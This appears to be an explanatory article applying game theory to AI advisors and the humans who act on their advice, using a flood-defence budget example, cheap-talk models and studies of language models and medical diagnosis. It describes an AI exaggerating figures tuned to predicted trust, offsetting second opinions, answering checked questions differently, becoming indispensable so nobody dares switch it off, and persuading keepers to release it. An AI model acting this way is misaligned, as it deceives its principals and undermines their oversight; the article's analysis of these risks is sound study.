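# The game between a highly capable AI advisor and the humans it advises

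## Why advice from an AI is a game

An AI advisor is an AI system that uses what it observes to answer a question, make a prediction or recommend a course of action, but does not carry out the decision. The people who receive the advice and decide what to do are its principal, a term from economics. A principal can be a patient, a company board or a national government. Economists have long used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study brokers, lawyers and other experts who know more than their clients. AI safety researchers face a harder version of this problem, because the advisor they have in mind may know far more than its principal and be far better at predicting what the principal will do with the advice.

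### The hope that an AI could just answer questions

Much of the early interest in AI advisors came from people worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Such a system could do enormous damage if it acted on flawed goals, so some of them proposed building an "oracle", which has no physical means of acting and exchanges only text with its users. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines this proposal at length. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues its own long-range objectives. According to *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014), a set of notes on the chapter that compares them, Bostrom thinks a genie is more dangerous than an oracle because anyone prepared to lock a genie up might do better to give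 it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, argues that libertarians and communists would want to put different values into an AI that runs things, but could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This argument works for questions of fact but much less well for advice, because a system that answers "what should we do?" needs some standard of what is good for the people asking. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an overview of the debate, therefore treats building a safe advisor as no easier than giving an AI human values in full.

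Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* argues that AI advisors could help humanity avoid a runaway acceleration of AI development, if that really is a danger. For this to work, people must trust the advisors, the advisors must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding out what is true, and those methods must be shared widely enough that people and advisors can trust one another's reasoning. In one scenario, almost everyone in the world hears the same well-founded warning and knows that everyone else has heard it, and the resulting wave of public opinion stops the race to develop AI. In another, rival governments take similar strategic advice and so avoid attacking each other out of uncertainty. Goldhaber also lists reasons for doubt, including that nobody may be able to validate the advice and that AI companies have an incentive to play down catastrophic risks.

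Goldhaber's scenarios depend on how people react at every step, and so do the dangers of an oracle. The companion paper on oracles describes an AI that talks its keepers into releasing it, gives them a brilliant technology with an undetectable flaw, or becomes so useful that nobody dares turn it off. It also reports a small experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI against volunteers who stood to gain ten dollars by keeping the box shut. He talked three of the five into opening it. Five trials at those stakes are weak evidence of how often a real keeper would give in, but they show that a person can talk someone into opening the box using text alone.

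An advisor's words have effects only because someone believes them, doubts them or does the opposite. If an advisor chooses its words based on their effects, it has to consider those reactions. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asked whether an oracle would think about the consequences of its answers, and whether it would care about them in the way the questioner does. Game theory makes both questions precise.

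### The flood-defence game

Suppose a city council must decide how much to spend on flood defence, and the right amount is between $0 and $100 million. An AI has worked out the right amount by analysing the river, the rainfall records and the embankments, but the council considers every amount in that range equally likely to be right. The AI recommends an amount, and the council then decides how much to spend.

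| Term | Meaning | In the flood example |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Someone or something whose choices affect the result | The AI (advisor) and the council (principal) |
| State | The fact on which the right decision depends | The right amount to spend, θ |
| Action | The choice that finally affects the world | The amount the council spends, *a* |
| Payoff | A number that ranks the outcomes for one player | For the council, −(*a* − θ)²: an error of 20 million costs four times as much as an error of 10 million |
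| Belief | The probabilities a player gives to what it does not know | Before the advice, the council's even spread from 0 to 100 |
| Strategy | A full plan of what to do in each case | For the AI, which sum to name for each θ; for the council, how much to spend for each sum it might hear |
| Best response | The strategy with the highest expected payoff, given what the other player does | If the AI always names θ, the council should spend exactly that |
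| Equilibrium | A pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own, given the other's | Explained below |

The council's strategy is called the reaction rule, and it maps what the advisor says to what the principal then does. Without advice, the council's best choice is to spend 50 million, the middle of the range, which gives an expected loss of 100²/12, or about 833 points. If the council gets perfect advice and follows it, the loss is zero.

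Now suppose that the AI has exactly the council's payoff, but that the council, out of habit, cuts every request by a fifth. The right amount is 60 million. If the AI names 60, the council spends 48 and loses 144 points. The AI's best response is to name 75, since four fifths of 75 is 60. That figure is false as a description of the river, but it gets the right wall built. It is an equilibrium for the AI to ask for a quarter too much and the council to cut by a fifth. It is also an equilibrium for the AI to name the true sum and the council to spend it. In a third equilibrium, the council spends 50 whatever the AI says, and the AI repeats the same sum every year. Neither side can improve matters alone, so the city goes on losing 833 points on average, although both players want the same thing. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for both players, and the meaning of a message in it comes from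 what the listener does in response.

### What "goal" means here

A game-theoretic description requires only that the AI's behaviour look goal-directed. It applies whether or not the AI has consciousness, feelings or intentions. A practical test is to change the council's reaction rule and see whether the AI's advice changes so as to bring about the same result. If the council's cut grows from a fifth to a quarter and the AI's figure rises from 75 to 80, which keeps the result at 60, the AI is behaving as a player. If it reports 60 whatever the council does, the council can treat it as a measuring instrument, like a river gauge.

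People disagree about whether a very capable question-answerer could remain a tool. Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, argues that it could not, because correct answers are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so a system that finds them must already be steering its own thinking and information-gathering towards a goal. *Superintelligence 16*, the next instalment of the same reading group, records a similar argument from Bostrom, that a strong enough search process more or less amounts to a goal. It also records the objection that people run powerful constraint solvers every day without an agent emerging from the search. The objection has some force, because steering towards a correct answer does not by itself mean steering the person who reads it. But training can lead a system to steer the reader too. The companion paper on oracles points out that an AI trained on human feedback learns which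 responses bring reward, and therefore learns to model the people who give it. If a city's engineers trained an advisor on the council's approval ratings, it would come to recommend sums that councils like, and we could predict its advice quite well by assuming that it wants approval, whatever went on inside it.

### Shared goals, a modest bias, opposed goals

In this game, Yudkowsky's question about caring becomes a question about the AI's payoff. Let that payoff be −(*a* − θ − *b*)², where *b* is the AI's bias, the distance between the action it wants and the action that is best for the principal. When *b* is zero, the AI and the principal share the same goal, and the only remaining problem is the one already described, that they may misunderstand each other.

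Let *b* be 10, perhaps because the developers penalised the AI more for floods than for waste. If the council spends whatever the AI names, the AI's best response is to name 10 million too much. The council then loses 100 points every time, which is still less than an eighth of what it loses with no advice. A council that notices the habit will subtract 10, and the AI's best response is then to add 20. These adjustments cannot settle at full honesty, because if each message let the council work out the true figure and spend it, an AI that knew the figure was 60 would gain by sending the message for 70. With a modest bias, advice can therefore be useful but not perfectly precise, at least when the council cannot check it.

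If their goals are opposed, the AI gains whatever the council loses. The council can hold its expected loss to 833 points by ignoring the advice and spending 50, and the AI can keep it from doing any better by naming the same sum whatever the right amount is. So a council that understands its position gains nothing from the advisor, but one that misjudges it and trusts the AI completely can lose far more. The AI can then name 0 whenever the right amount is above 50 and 100 whenever it is below, which raises the expected loss to about 5,833 points, seven times the loss without an advisor.

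The oracle literature suggests limiting the AI to answers such as "yes", "no" and "undetermined", to make manipulation slower. But in the flood game, even one such answer can greatly help or harm the council. The council asks only whether the right amount is above 50 million, and spends 75 million if the answer is "yes" and 25 million if it is "no". Honest answers cut its expected loss from 833 to 208. Reversed answers raise it to 2,708 if the council believes them. The companion paper acknowledges that an oracle with a narrow channel can still push people in a direction through the content of its answers.

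### Four gaps between advisor and principal

An advisor can be more capable than the people it advises in some ways but not others, so it helps to split the capability gap into four parts.

The *knowledge gap* is the set of facts relevant to the decision that the advisor knows and the principal does not. In the example, the AI knows θ and the city does not, which is the city's only reason for asking. If the two share goals, a wider knowledge gap only helps the city.

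The *prediction gap* is that the advisor can predict the principal's reactions much better than the principal can predict the advisor's. An AI that has read twenty years of council minutes knows about the one-fifth cut, and may know which councillor gives way when a newspaper mentions drowning. The council has no comparable information about the AI. The gap also affects testing, because an oracle that can work out which questions its keepers will check may answer those differently. The companion paper therefore recommends choosing the test questions at random after the answers are in. A very accurate forecaster also has to allow for how its forecast changes what people do, and so perhaps the outcome.

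The *verification gap* is the principal's inability to tell good advice from bad before acting, and sometimes even after. Suppose the AI recommends a wall high enough for a flood that comes once in 200 years on average. Such a flood has only about a 14% chance of arriving within 30 years, so the councillors will most likely retire without learning whether the advice was sound. The gap remains even if the advisor is honest. Grace argues that if an AI previews its plans for human approval but has misunderstood what people value and does not know where, it cannot point out the detail that would have made them refuse. A large knowledge gap can also exist with hardly any verification gap. The principal may be unable to find the prime factors of a huge number, but anyone with a computer can check the AI's answer by multiplying the factors together.

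The *leverage gap* is that the AI's position lets it do more to the principal than the principal can do to the AI by refusing or punishing it. Suppose the city has dismissed its own hydrologists and every flood warning now comes from the AI. Switching it off would leave the city without warnings in the next storm, while the AI, or the company behind it, might lose one contract out of thousands. The council still has the formal right to refuse, but has lost much of its bargaining power.

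### How wide the gap already is in medicine

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced that its system MAI-DxO, which directs other companies' language models through a diagnosis, had far outscored doctors in a test of diagnosis. A paper in *Science* appeared the same day. The test first appeared in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). Its developers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or the AI starts with little information, asks questions, orders tests and gives a diagnosis when ready. A separate language model holds the case file and releases information on request.

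EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of these cases. Physicians did so in 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references. Looking things up closed 14 points of the 61-point gap, which suggests that most of the system's advantage came from how it used the information. On a separate set of more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

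The comparison was with individual physicians, though hospitals tend to send cases this hard to specialists. A simulation also cannot show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that researchers at Beth Israel and Harvard Medical School have already tried an OpenAI model on the records of emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, and in one case it correctly suspected that a history of lupus, an autoimmune condition, explained what was wrong with the patient.

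The Microsoft figures also illustrate the verification gap. If a doctor who is right in 36% of the hard cases forms an opinion before seeing the system's, and overrules the system whenever the two differ, the final diagnosis is always the doctor's own and accuracy stays at 36%. Accepting every diagnosis from the system gives 83%. To do better than that, the doctor has to identify some of the 17% of cases in which the system is wrong without overruling it in as many cases in which it is right, and on cases like these the doctor's own opinion is a poor guide to which are which.

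## What an advisor says when it can predict the reaction

People differ in how far they move from their first opinion toward an advisor's. Psychologists measure this with a number called the weight of advice. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway, and 1 means they adopted it.

Suppose the city council in the flood example now has an old survey of the river, which gives it an estimate of its own, 20 million. Let *P* be this prior estimate, *m* the sum the AI names and *w* the weight the council gives it. The council spends

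*a* = (1 − *w*)*P* + *wm*.

If the AI wants the council to spend *t*, and knows both *P* and *w*, it can set *a* equal to *t* and solve for the message:

*m* = *P* + (*t* − *P*)/*w*.

With *P* = 20, *w* = 0.5 and *t* = 60, the AI names 100. The council goes halfway from 20 to 100 and spends 60. If the AI had named 60, the council would have spent 40.

The council spends the same amount whatever weight above zero it gives the AI's advice. A more suspicious council, with *w* = 0.25, is told 180 and still spends 60. If the AI can predict the council's scepticism and name any sum, the council is protected only if it gives the advice no weight at all.

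The same scepticism also leads people to reject honest advice that is correct. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) replaces the single weight with two rates, which measure how often people follow the AI when it is right and how often they follow it when it is wrong. If the two rates are equal, accuracy rises linearly with that shared rate, from the person's own level to the AI's. In Microsoft's test of hard medical cases, a doctor who accepted the system's answer in a random half of their disagreements would improve from 36% accuracy to about 60%, compared with 83% for the system alone.

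An advisor has to learn the weight *w* by observing what people do, not by asking them how much they trust it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the groups.

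### Exaggeration by an AI that means well

The formula works the same way whether *t* serves the AI or the council, so an AI that shares the council's goals also has to exaggerate, as it did when the council cut every request by a fifth. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) makes the more general point that when users follow an algorithm only part of the time, the best recommendation differs from the best decision. The paper also gives a method for computing recommendations that allow for partial adherence.

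*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested on real people whether an AI could help them more by exaggerating its confidence. The researchers first collected nearly 8,000 answers to questions such as which US city a photograph showed. Participants answered, saw the advice with its level of confidence, and could then revise their answer. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants. People changed their response about half the time. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict who would change their answer and by how much, then used the predictions to work out which displayed confidence would lead to the best final answers. They found that the AI should overstate its confidence while keeping its recommended answer the same.

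In new experiments this raised accuracy on nearly all of the four tasks. In a follow-up on two of the tasks with British participants, final accuracy was 5.2 points higher than with the honest confidence levels. The gains were larger where the advice was right about 90% of the time than where it was right 78%, which makes sense, because inflated confidence also draws people towards wrong answers. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use. They also assumed that people would not adapt to the exaggeration, though people probably would over years of advice.

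### How distrust and exaggeration feed each other

How people adapt depends on what they check. Suppose the right amount was 60 million, the AI named 100 million and the council spent 60 million. If the council compares its own spending with the right amount, it finds nothing to correct and keeps *w* at 0.5. But if it compares the AI's figure with the right amount, it sees an overstatement of 40 million and trusts the AI less. At *w* = 0.4 the AI has to name 120 million to get the same wall built, and at 0.25 it has to name 180 million. The AI has to exaggerate more and more, even though the city builds the right wall every time.

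If the AI is biased, the spiral occurs even when the council judges by results. Suppose the right amount is 50 and the AI wants 60, a bias of 10 as before. After each decision, the council learns that 50 was right, works out which weight would have produced 50, and uses that weight the next time it faces the same decision.

| Round | Council's weight | AI names | Council spends |
|---|---|---|---|
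| 1 | 0.50 | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 127 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 162 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 210 | 60 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 1,085 | 60 |

Each round, the council gives the AI's advice a quarter less weight, and the AI exaggerates more to make up for it. By the tenth round the council hardly believes the AI, but it still overspends by 10 million.

The spiral stops if exaggeration also harms the advisor. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) analyses an advisor that suffers for misreporting, through legal penalties, the work of fabrication or moral discomfort, and the harm grows faster as the lie gets bigger. The advisor inflates its figures until adding another million would hurt it as much as it helps. Developers could create a similar deterrent for an AI by penalising inflated figures in training, provided that they can find out the true ones. They could also score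 the AI on accuracy, though a forecast that people act on can change the outcome used to score it.

Credulous listeners can also stop the AI from inflating its figures further, at their own expense. Suppose the AI sends one figure to many towns on the same river, each of which needs 50 million, and wants them to spend 60 on average. One town in five spends whatever the AI names, while the others know it exaggerates and spend 50. The AI then names 100, which brings the average to 60. It has no reason to go higher, because that would push the average above its target. If only one town in ten is credulous, the AI names 150, and each of those towns wastes 100 million. Kartik and colleagues prove that an advisor in this position always gets the average response it wants, even though the sophisticated listeners are not fooled. They had financial analysts in mind, and their result gives regulators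 a reason to separate a bank's research from its deal-making even if experienced investors can protect themselves.

### When the scale runs out

A real budget has a ceiling. If the AI can name only sums between 0 and 100 million, a council with *P* = 20 and *w* = 0.5 will spend between 10 and 60 million. An AI that wants the council to spend 60, 75 or 100 million has to name 100 million, so the council cannot tell which of the three it wants.

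Suppose the AI shares the council's goals, and that when it names 100, the right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. The council spends 60 and loses 533 points on average. If the council understood that "100" now means "at least 60", it would spend 80 and lose 133 on average. More distrust makes the outcome worse when the AI is honest, because at *w* = 0.25 the council spends at most 40. But that limit finally makes scepticism useful against a biased AI, which cannot push spending above 40 either.

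Kartik and colleagues note that when the scale has an upper limit, inflated messages fully reveal the truth only up to some point below that limit. In a companion model with limits at both ends and some naive listeners, Ottaviani and Squintani find that the advisor inflates its language and decisions are biased. Its messages still convey more information than they would if every listener were fully strategic, because a biased advisor could then send only coarse messages.

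### What it takes to decode the advice

With shared goals and enough room on the scale, exaggeration is harmless if the council decodes it correctly, and people can do this sort of decoding with each other. In *Communication in context*, an experiment by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, a sender made a non-binding promise of a share of $10 to a receiver, who could either play or take a safe $2. When two senders competed for one receiver, the average promise in the laboratory rose from $4.90 to $5.90, but neither the amounts senders gave nor the amounts receivers expected changed significantly. More than half of the lone senders who promised $6 gave nothing. Under competition, fewer than a fifth of those who promised $6 gave nothing, and both senders and receivers treated that promise much like an ordinary promise of $5.

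These participants had an advantage the council lacks, because senders and receivers came from the same population and could imagine themselves in each other's role. To decode the AI's figure, the council has to know how much weight the AI expects the council to give it. A figure of 100 means 60 if the AI assumes a weight of 0.5, but 84 if it assumes 0.8. The council also has to know whether the AI has reached the top of the scale and how biased the AI is. Without knowing the bias, the council can recover only what the AI wants.

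Misjudging the weight can lose the council many points. If the AI names 100 on the assumption that *w* is 0.5 and the true weight is 0.6, the council spends 68 and loses 64 points. An honest 60 would still have been worse, because the council would have spent 44 and lost 256. But if the council has come to trust the AI completely, it spends the full 100 and loses 1,600 points, whereas with an honest figure it would have lost none. In this example, exaggeration gives a worse result than honesty once the true weight passes two thirds, so a well-meaning AI that exaggerates is most dangerous to the people who trust it most.

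### A second opinion the advisor can predict

A council might try to protect itself by asking another AI. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies what happens if the first advisor can predict the second opinion. In its example, an employee gets a recommendation from the company's own system and may also ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The company's system can get the answer the employee would hear by putting the same question to the same chatbot, but it can't predict whether the employee will ask.

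In their model, the person averages a prior estimate, the advisor's figure and, if consulted, the chatbot's figure, and gives more weight to whichever seems more precise. Without a chatbot, the advisor's best message is the formula derived above. With one, the advisor adds a correction that pushes its figure away from the chatbot's. If the council gives all three figures equal weight, and consults the chatbot with probability *p*, the correction is

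[4*p*/(9 − 5*p*)] × (*t* − *c*),

where *c* is the chatbot's figure. The advisor corrects more strongly the more likely the council is to ask.

Suppose the advisor wants 60 and the chatbot's answer is 30. If the council never asks the chatbot, the advisor names 100 as before. If the council always asks, the advisor names 130, because the average of 20, 130 and 30 is 60. In both cases the advisor gets exactly what it wants. If the council asks 60% of the time, the advisor compromises and names 112. The council then spends 54 if it asks and 66 if it doesn't, so either way the advisor misses by 6 and loses 36 points.

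That is the advisor's worst case in this example. Liu and Sinchaisri prove that the advisor's loss always peaks when the council consults the chatbot at some rate between never and always, because the advisor has to choose one figure for two situations that call for different ones. The loss also grows with the council's trust in the chatbot. Asking the same public chatbot every time therefore gives no protection against an advisor that knows about it. A source that the advisor cannot fully predict leaves it with an error it cannot remove, but this also hurts a well-meaning advisor.

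The researchers tested parts of the model in an online "City Manager Game" with 69 participants, who played it as a university course assignment. In each of 32 main rounds, participants forecast a number, such as how many people would apply for a city grant, and could revise their forecast after seeing advice. The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from "enterprise AI", "personal AI" or a human expert. When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first forecast, 0.37 to the enterprise AI and 0.28 to the personal AI.

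When participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's figure, they saw it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code, but in only 24.6% with a ten-character code. Most people were consistent across the two four-character rounds, with 28 never seeing the figure, 29 seeing it both times and only 12 seeing it once. If everyone had been equally likely to look, about 34 would have seen it once. So an advisor that knew each person's habits would mostly face people who nearly always or nearly never ask, and its loss would be small.

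The last part of the game tested a simple form of counteraction. The enterprise AI's figure was as far from the right answer as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction, so that a plain average of the two would be exact. The mean error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 in favour of counteraction to 4.5 against it, so the improvement may be due to chance. The two errors did not fully cancel because participants held on to their own first forecasts.

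The weight *w* is also hard to estimate. For the enterprise AI on its own, pooling all rounds gave an estimate of 0.65, while averaging person by person gave 0.38. Pooling gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast. An AI in the flood game that relied on the lower figure would name 125, and if the higher figure were correct, the council would spend 88 instead of 60.

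### What if the human could read the machine's strategy?

The advisor has done all the predicting so far. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, considers the reverse case, in which a human can read the machine's strategy and the machine cannot predict the human's. He proves that no machine can then be superhuman in every game. The published version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (Ismail, 2024), presents the result as a contradiction between four assumptions:

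- The machine is superhuman. It outperforms a representative human in at least one game, the human never outperforms it in any, and experts never judge its play to be below the human average.
- The human has access to the machine's strategy at every point in the game.
- The human is rational, and so chooses the best response to that strategy.
- The human is unpredictable to the machine.

Ismail's proof needs only one game in which the machine fails, and he uses the centipede game. Two players take turns to continue or stop. Continuing increases the total payoff but lets the other player stop and take the better share. On the last turn, the player whose turn it is gets more by stopping, so the other player does better to stop on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, back to the first. Yet in experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly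 continue at first and earn much more as a result.

A machine that usually stopped at once would play worse than the average person, so it would not count as superhuman. Ismail calculates that it must continue on the first move at least a quarter of the time. But a human who has read its strategy can choose the most profitable moment to stop, and the machine cannot predict that choice and stop earlier. When they play the game in both roles, the human does better overall, which contradicts the assumption that the machine is superhuman.

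The impossibility proof is narrower than it sounds because it relies on a very demanding definition of "superhuman". A machine fails the definition if it earns less than its opponent in a single game, even if both earn far more than they would by stopping immediately. A machine could therefore fail by losing at centipede and still be able to manipulate a city council.

The assumption of access is also hard to meet. King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024) explains that the human must understand the machine's strategy as well as have access to it. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than humans, even knowing its goals. Ismail's human can partly get around this by copying the program. A council could give copies of its advisor the same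 river data with different descriptions of the council, and see how the recommended sum changes. That would reveal some of the AI's responses, though not its whole strategy, and an AI that recognised the test might respond differently.

An advisor can predict a person's reaction without a digital clone of their brain, so the strict regulation of brain cloning that Ismail recommends would not be enough to keep people unpredictable. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained small networks on twelve facts about each person and question. Among people who changed their response, the networks accounted for 73% of the variation in the size of the change.

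### Would it help to be unpredictable?

In the centipede game the human is trying to earn more than the machine, but a council that wants to build the right wall may do worse if it is hard to predict. Suppose the council randomly picks the weight it gives the AI's recommendation, either 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chances, and the AI knows the odds but not the pick. An AI aiming for 60 does best by recommending 84, and the council then spends either 36 or 68. If 60 was the right amount, the council loses 320 points on average, while a predictable council would lose none. If the right amount was 50 and the AI has a bias of 10, the council loses 260 points on average instead of 100.

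The algebra gives a general result. If the random weight has mean *μ* and variance *v*, let *k* = *μ*²/(*μ*² + *v*). When the AI responds as well as it can to the odds, the council's expected loss is

*k* × (loss from doing what the AI wants) + (1 − *k*) × (loss from ignoring the AI).

In the example, *k* is 0.8, and with the biased AI the loss is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 260. This is a weighted average of the losses from two simple policies, letting the AI have its way and ignoring it, so random reactions can never do better than the better of the two. If an AI is so biased that confusing it would help, the council would do even better to ignore it.

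Unpredictability is more useful in checking the advice than in reacting to it. The shorter paper on oracles recommended choosing test questions at random after the AI has answered, and a council could pick past recommendations the same way and send them to an independent engineer. If the AI shares the council's goals, the council's reaction to the advice should be easy to predict. When *w* is 1, the formula gives *m* = *t*, so such an AI does best by naming the true amount.

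## How much a biased advisor reveals

An AI can manipulate a council that gives all advice a fixed weight. The council could do better by asking why the AI named the figure it did. Suppose the council knows how much more the AI wants to spend than the city needs and interprets each message accordingly, and the AI expects this. How much the council then learns from the AI depends on whether the AI can commit in advance to a rule for what it will say.

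### An advisor that cannot bind itself

Economists call an advisor's messages *cheap talk* when sending them does not itself affect the advisor's payoff, the listener cannot check them, and the advisor has made no binding promise about how it will report. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such messages can convey. In their model, the advisor in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

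The flood game shows why. We write every amount as a fraction of 100 million, so θ lies between 0 and 1 and a bias of 12 million is *b* = 0.12. The payoffs are the same as before, and precise messages still fail because, if the council believed the AI's figures, the AI would name a slightly higher one. A vague message is harder to exaggerate. If the AI can say only "low" or "high", exaggerating would move the council from a low sum to a high one, which may be a larger increase than the AI wants.

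Take two neighbouring intervals, one from *x* to *y* and the next from *y* to *z*. The council spends the midpoint of whichever interval the AI names. If the right amount is exactly *y*, the AI must find the two midpoints equally good. If it preferred the higher one, it would also prefer it when the truth was slightly below *y*, and would then name the wrong interval. Since the AI wants *y* + *b*, that sum has to lie halfway between the midpoints:

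*y* + *b* = (*x* + 2*y* + *z*)/4.

Rearranging gives

*z* − *y* = (*y* − *x*) + 4*b*.

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*, the lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. The lowest interval needs a positive length, so *N* intervals fit only if

*N*(*N* − 1) < 1/(2*b*).

With *b* = 0.12, the right-hand side is about 4.17, so two intervals fit (2 × 1 = 2) but three do not (3 × 2 = 6). The intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The AI tells the council whether the right amount is below or above 26 million, and the council spends 13 million if it is below and 63 million if it is above. If the AI knows the right amount is 20 million, it would like the council to spend 32 million, but it still says "low" because 13 million is closer to 32 million than 63 million is.

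The council's expected loss is 352 points, compared with 833 without advice. The AI's is 496, which is the council's 352 plus 144 for its own bias. If the council always learned the truth, it would lose nothing and the AI would lose only 144, so both do worse because the AI can't make a precise figure believable. The council would lose only 144 points if it let the AI spend the money, which is one argument for handing over the decision.

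When *b* reaches 0.25, 1/(2*b*) falls to 2 and two intervals no longer fit. The council then has no reason to believe anything said by an AI that wants 25 million more than the right amount. The change at that point is not sudden, because the advice already carries almost no information just before it. With a bias of 24 million, the lower interval runs only from 0 to 2 million, and the council's expected loss is 784.

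How much a biased AI can reveal depends on the size of its bias relative to the council's uncertainty. If the right amount could be anywhere up to a billion, an AI with a bias of 12 million could credibly distinguish six intervals. If the council has already narrowed the range to 48 million, four times the bias, the same AI can add nothing. Cheap talk from a biased advisor is therefore more useful for broad questions than for settling details. A cleverer AI does not help, because an AI that knew the right amount to the last dollar would give the council exactly the same advice as one that knew only whether it was above 26 million.

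### Several equilibria, and which one to expect

The council can hope for at most two intervals, and it may get only one. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals from one up to the maximum. With one interval, the AI's words carry no information and the council ignores them, which economists call babbling. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that the equilibrium with the most intervals is best for both sides on average, and that the listener does better in it as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Their proof that such equilibria exist contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* without changing the theorem.

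One reason to expect the most informative equilibrium is a test based on the case where the city needs no wall. An equilibrium passes if, in that case, the AI would not do better by convincing the council that the right amount is zero. Under babbling, the council spends 50 million, which is 38 million more than the AI wants. Spending nothing would be only 12 million less than the AI wants, so babbling fails. With two intervals, the council spends 13 million, only 1 million more than the AI wants, so that equilibrium passes. Sobel reports that, in the standard examples, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes this test.

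Words already have meanings before the game begins, which complicates the analysis. Suppose the AI says "at least 59 million" instead of "low" or "high". A council that believed it would spend about 80 million. The AI would prefer this to the usual 63 million if the right amount were above 59 million, but not if it were lower, so the council has a reason to believe the statement. If it does, the two-interval equilibrium breaks down. The economist Joseph Farrell proposed rejecting any equilibrium that such a statement would break. Sobel points out that this rejects every equilibrium in the leading examples, and considers it too strict. The exact number of intervals is therefore a less reliable prediction than the general result that bias makes credible advice less precise.

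### Rankings and proof

A council can sometimes learn more from a biased advisor by asking a different question. Suppose the city has two districts, each needing between 0 and 100 million, and the AI wants to spend 30 million too much on both. That bias is too large for the AI to say anything credible about either district alone, but it can credibly say which one needs more. The council then spends 67 million on that district and 33 million on the other, and its expected loss per district falls from 833 to 556. The AI has no reason to reverse the ranking, because the total is 100 million either way and it prefers that the needier district get the larger share. Sobel describes a general version of this result by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. The result requires the AI to be equally biased about both districts, so it would fail if the AI favoured one of them.

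The AI can also reveal more if it can prove what it says. Suppose it can prove that the right amount is at least any figure up to the true one, and the council always spends the lowest sum consistent with the proof. An AI that knows the right amount is 60 will then prove that it is at least 60, since a weaker proof would lead the council to spend less. The council learns the truth even though the AI wants it to overspend. This works only if the council can follow the proof, and many useful recommendations do not come with one.

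### What language models do in this game

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) tested eight language models in the advisor's position. Each model received the truth as a number between 0 and 1, its bias and the payoff rules, and was asked for one short message. Some prompts told the model to maximise its own payoff and others stressed honesty, but the choice of prompt made almost no difference. The full study used 39,569 calls to the models.

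The researchers measured information on a scale from 0, for messages unrelated to the true value, to 1, for messages that always show which of 20 equal bands contains the true value. The last column of this table leaves out Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the required format too often.

| Bias (millions) | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium (millions) | Information in that equilibrium | Information from the language models |
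|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2, 2–9, 9–19, 19–33, 33–51, 51–74, 74–100 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0–1, 1–18, 18–51, 51–100 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0–1, 1–35, 35–100 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 12 | 0–26, 26–100 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much as the equilibrium allows, by reporting the truth plus their bias. At the smallest bias, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. In the flood game, an AI with a bias of 12 would report a true figure of 60 as 72, and a council that knows the bias would subtract 12. People also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, according to experiments reviewed in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

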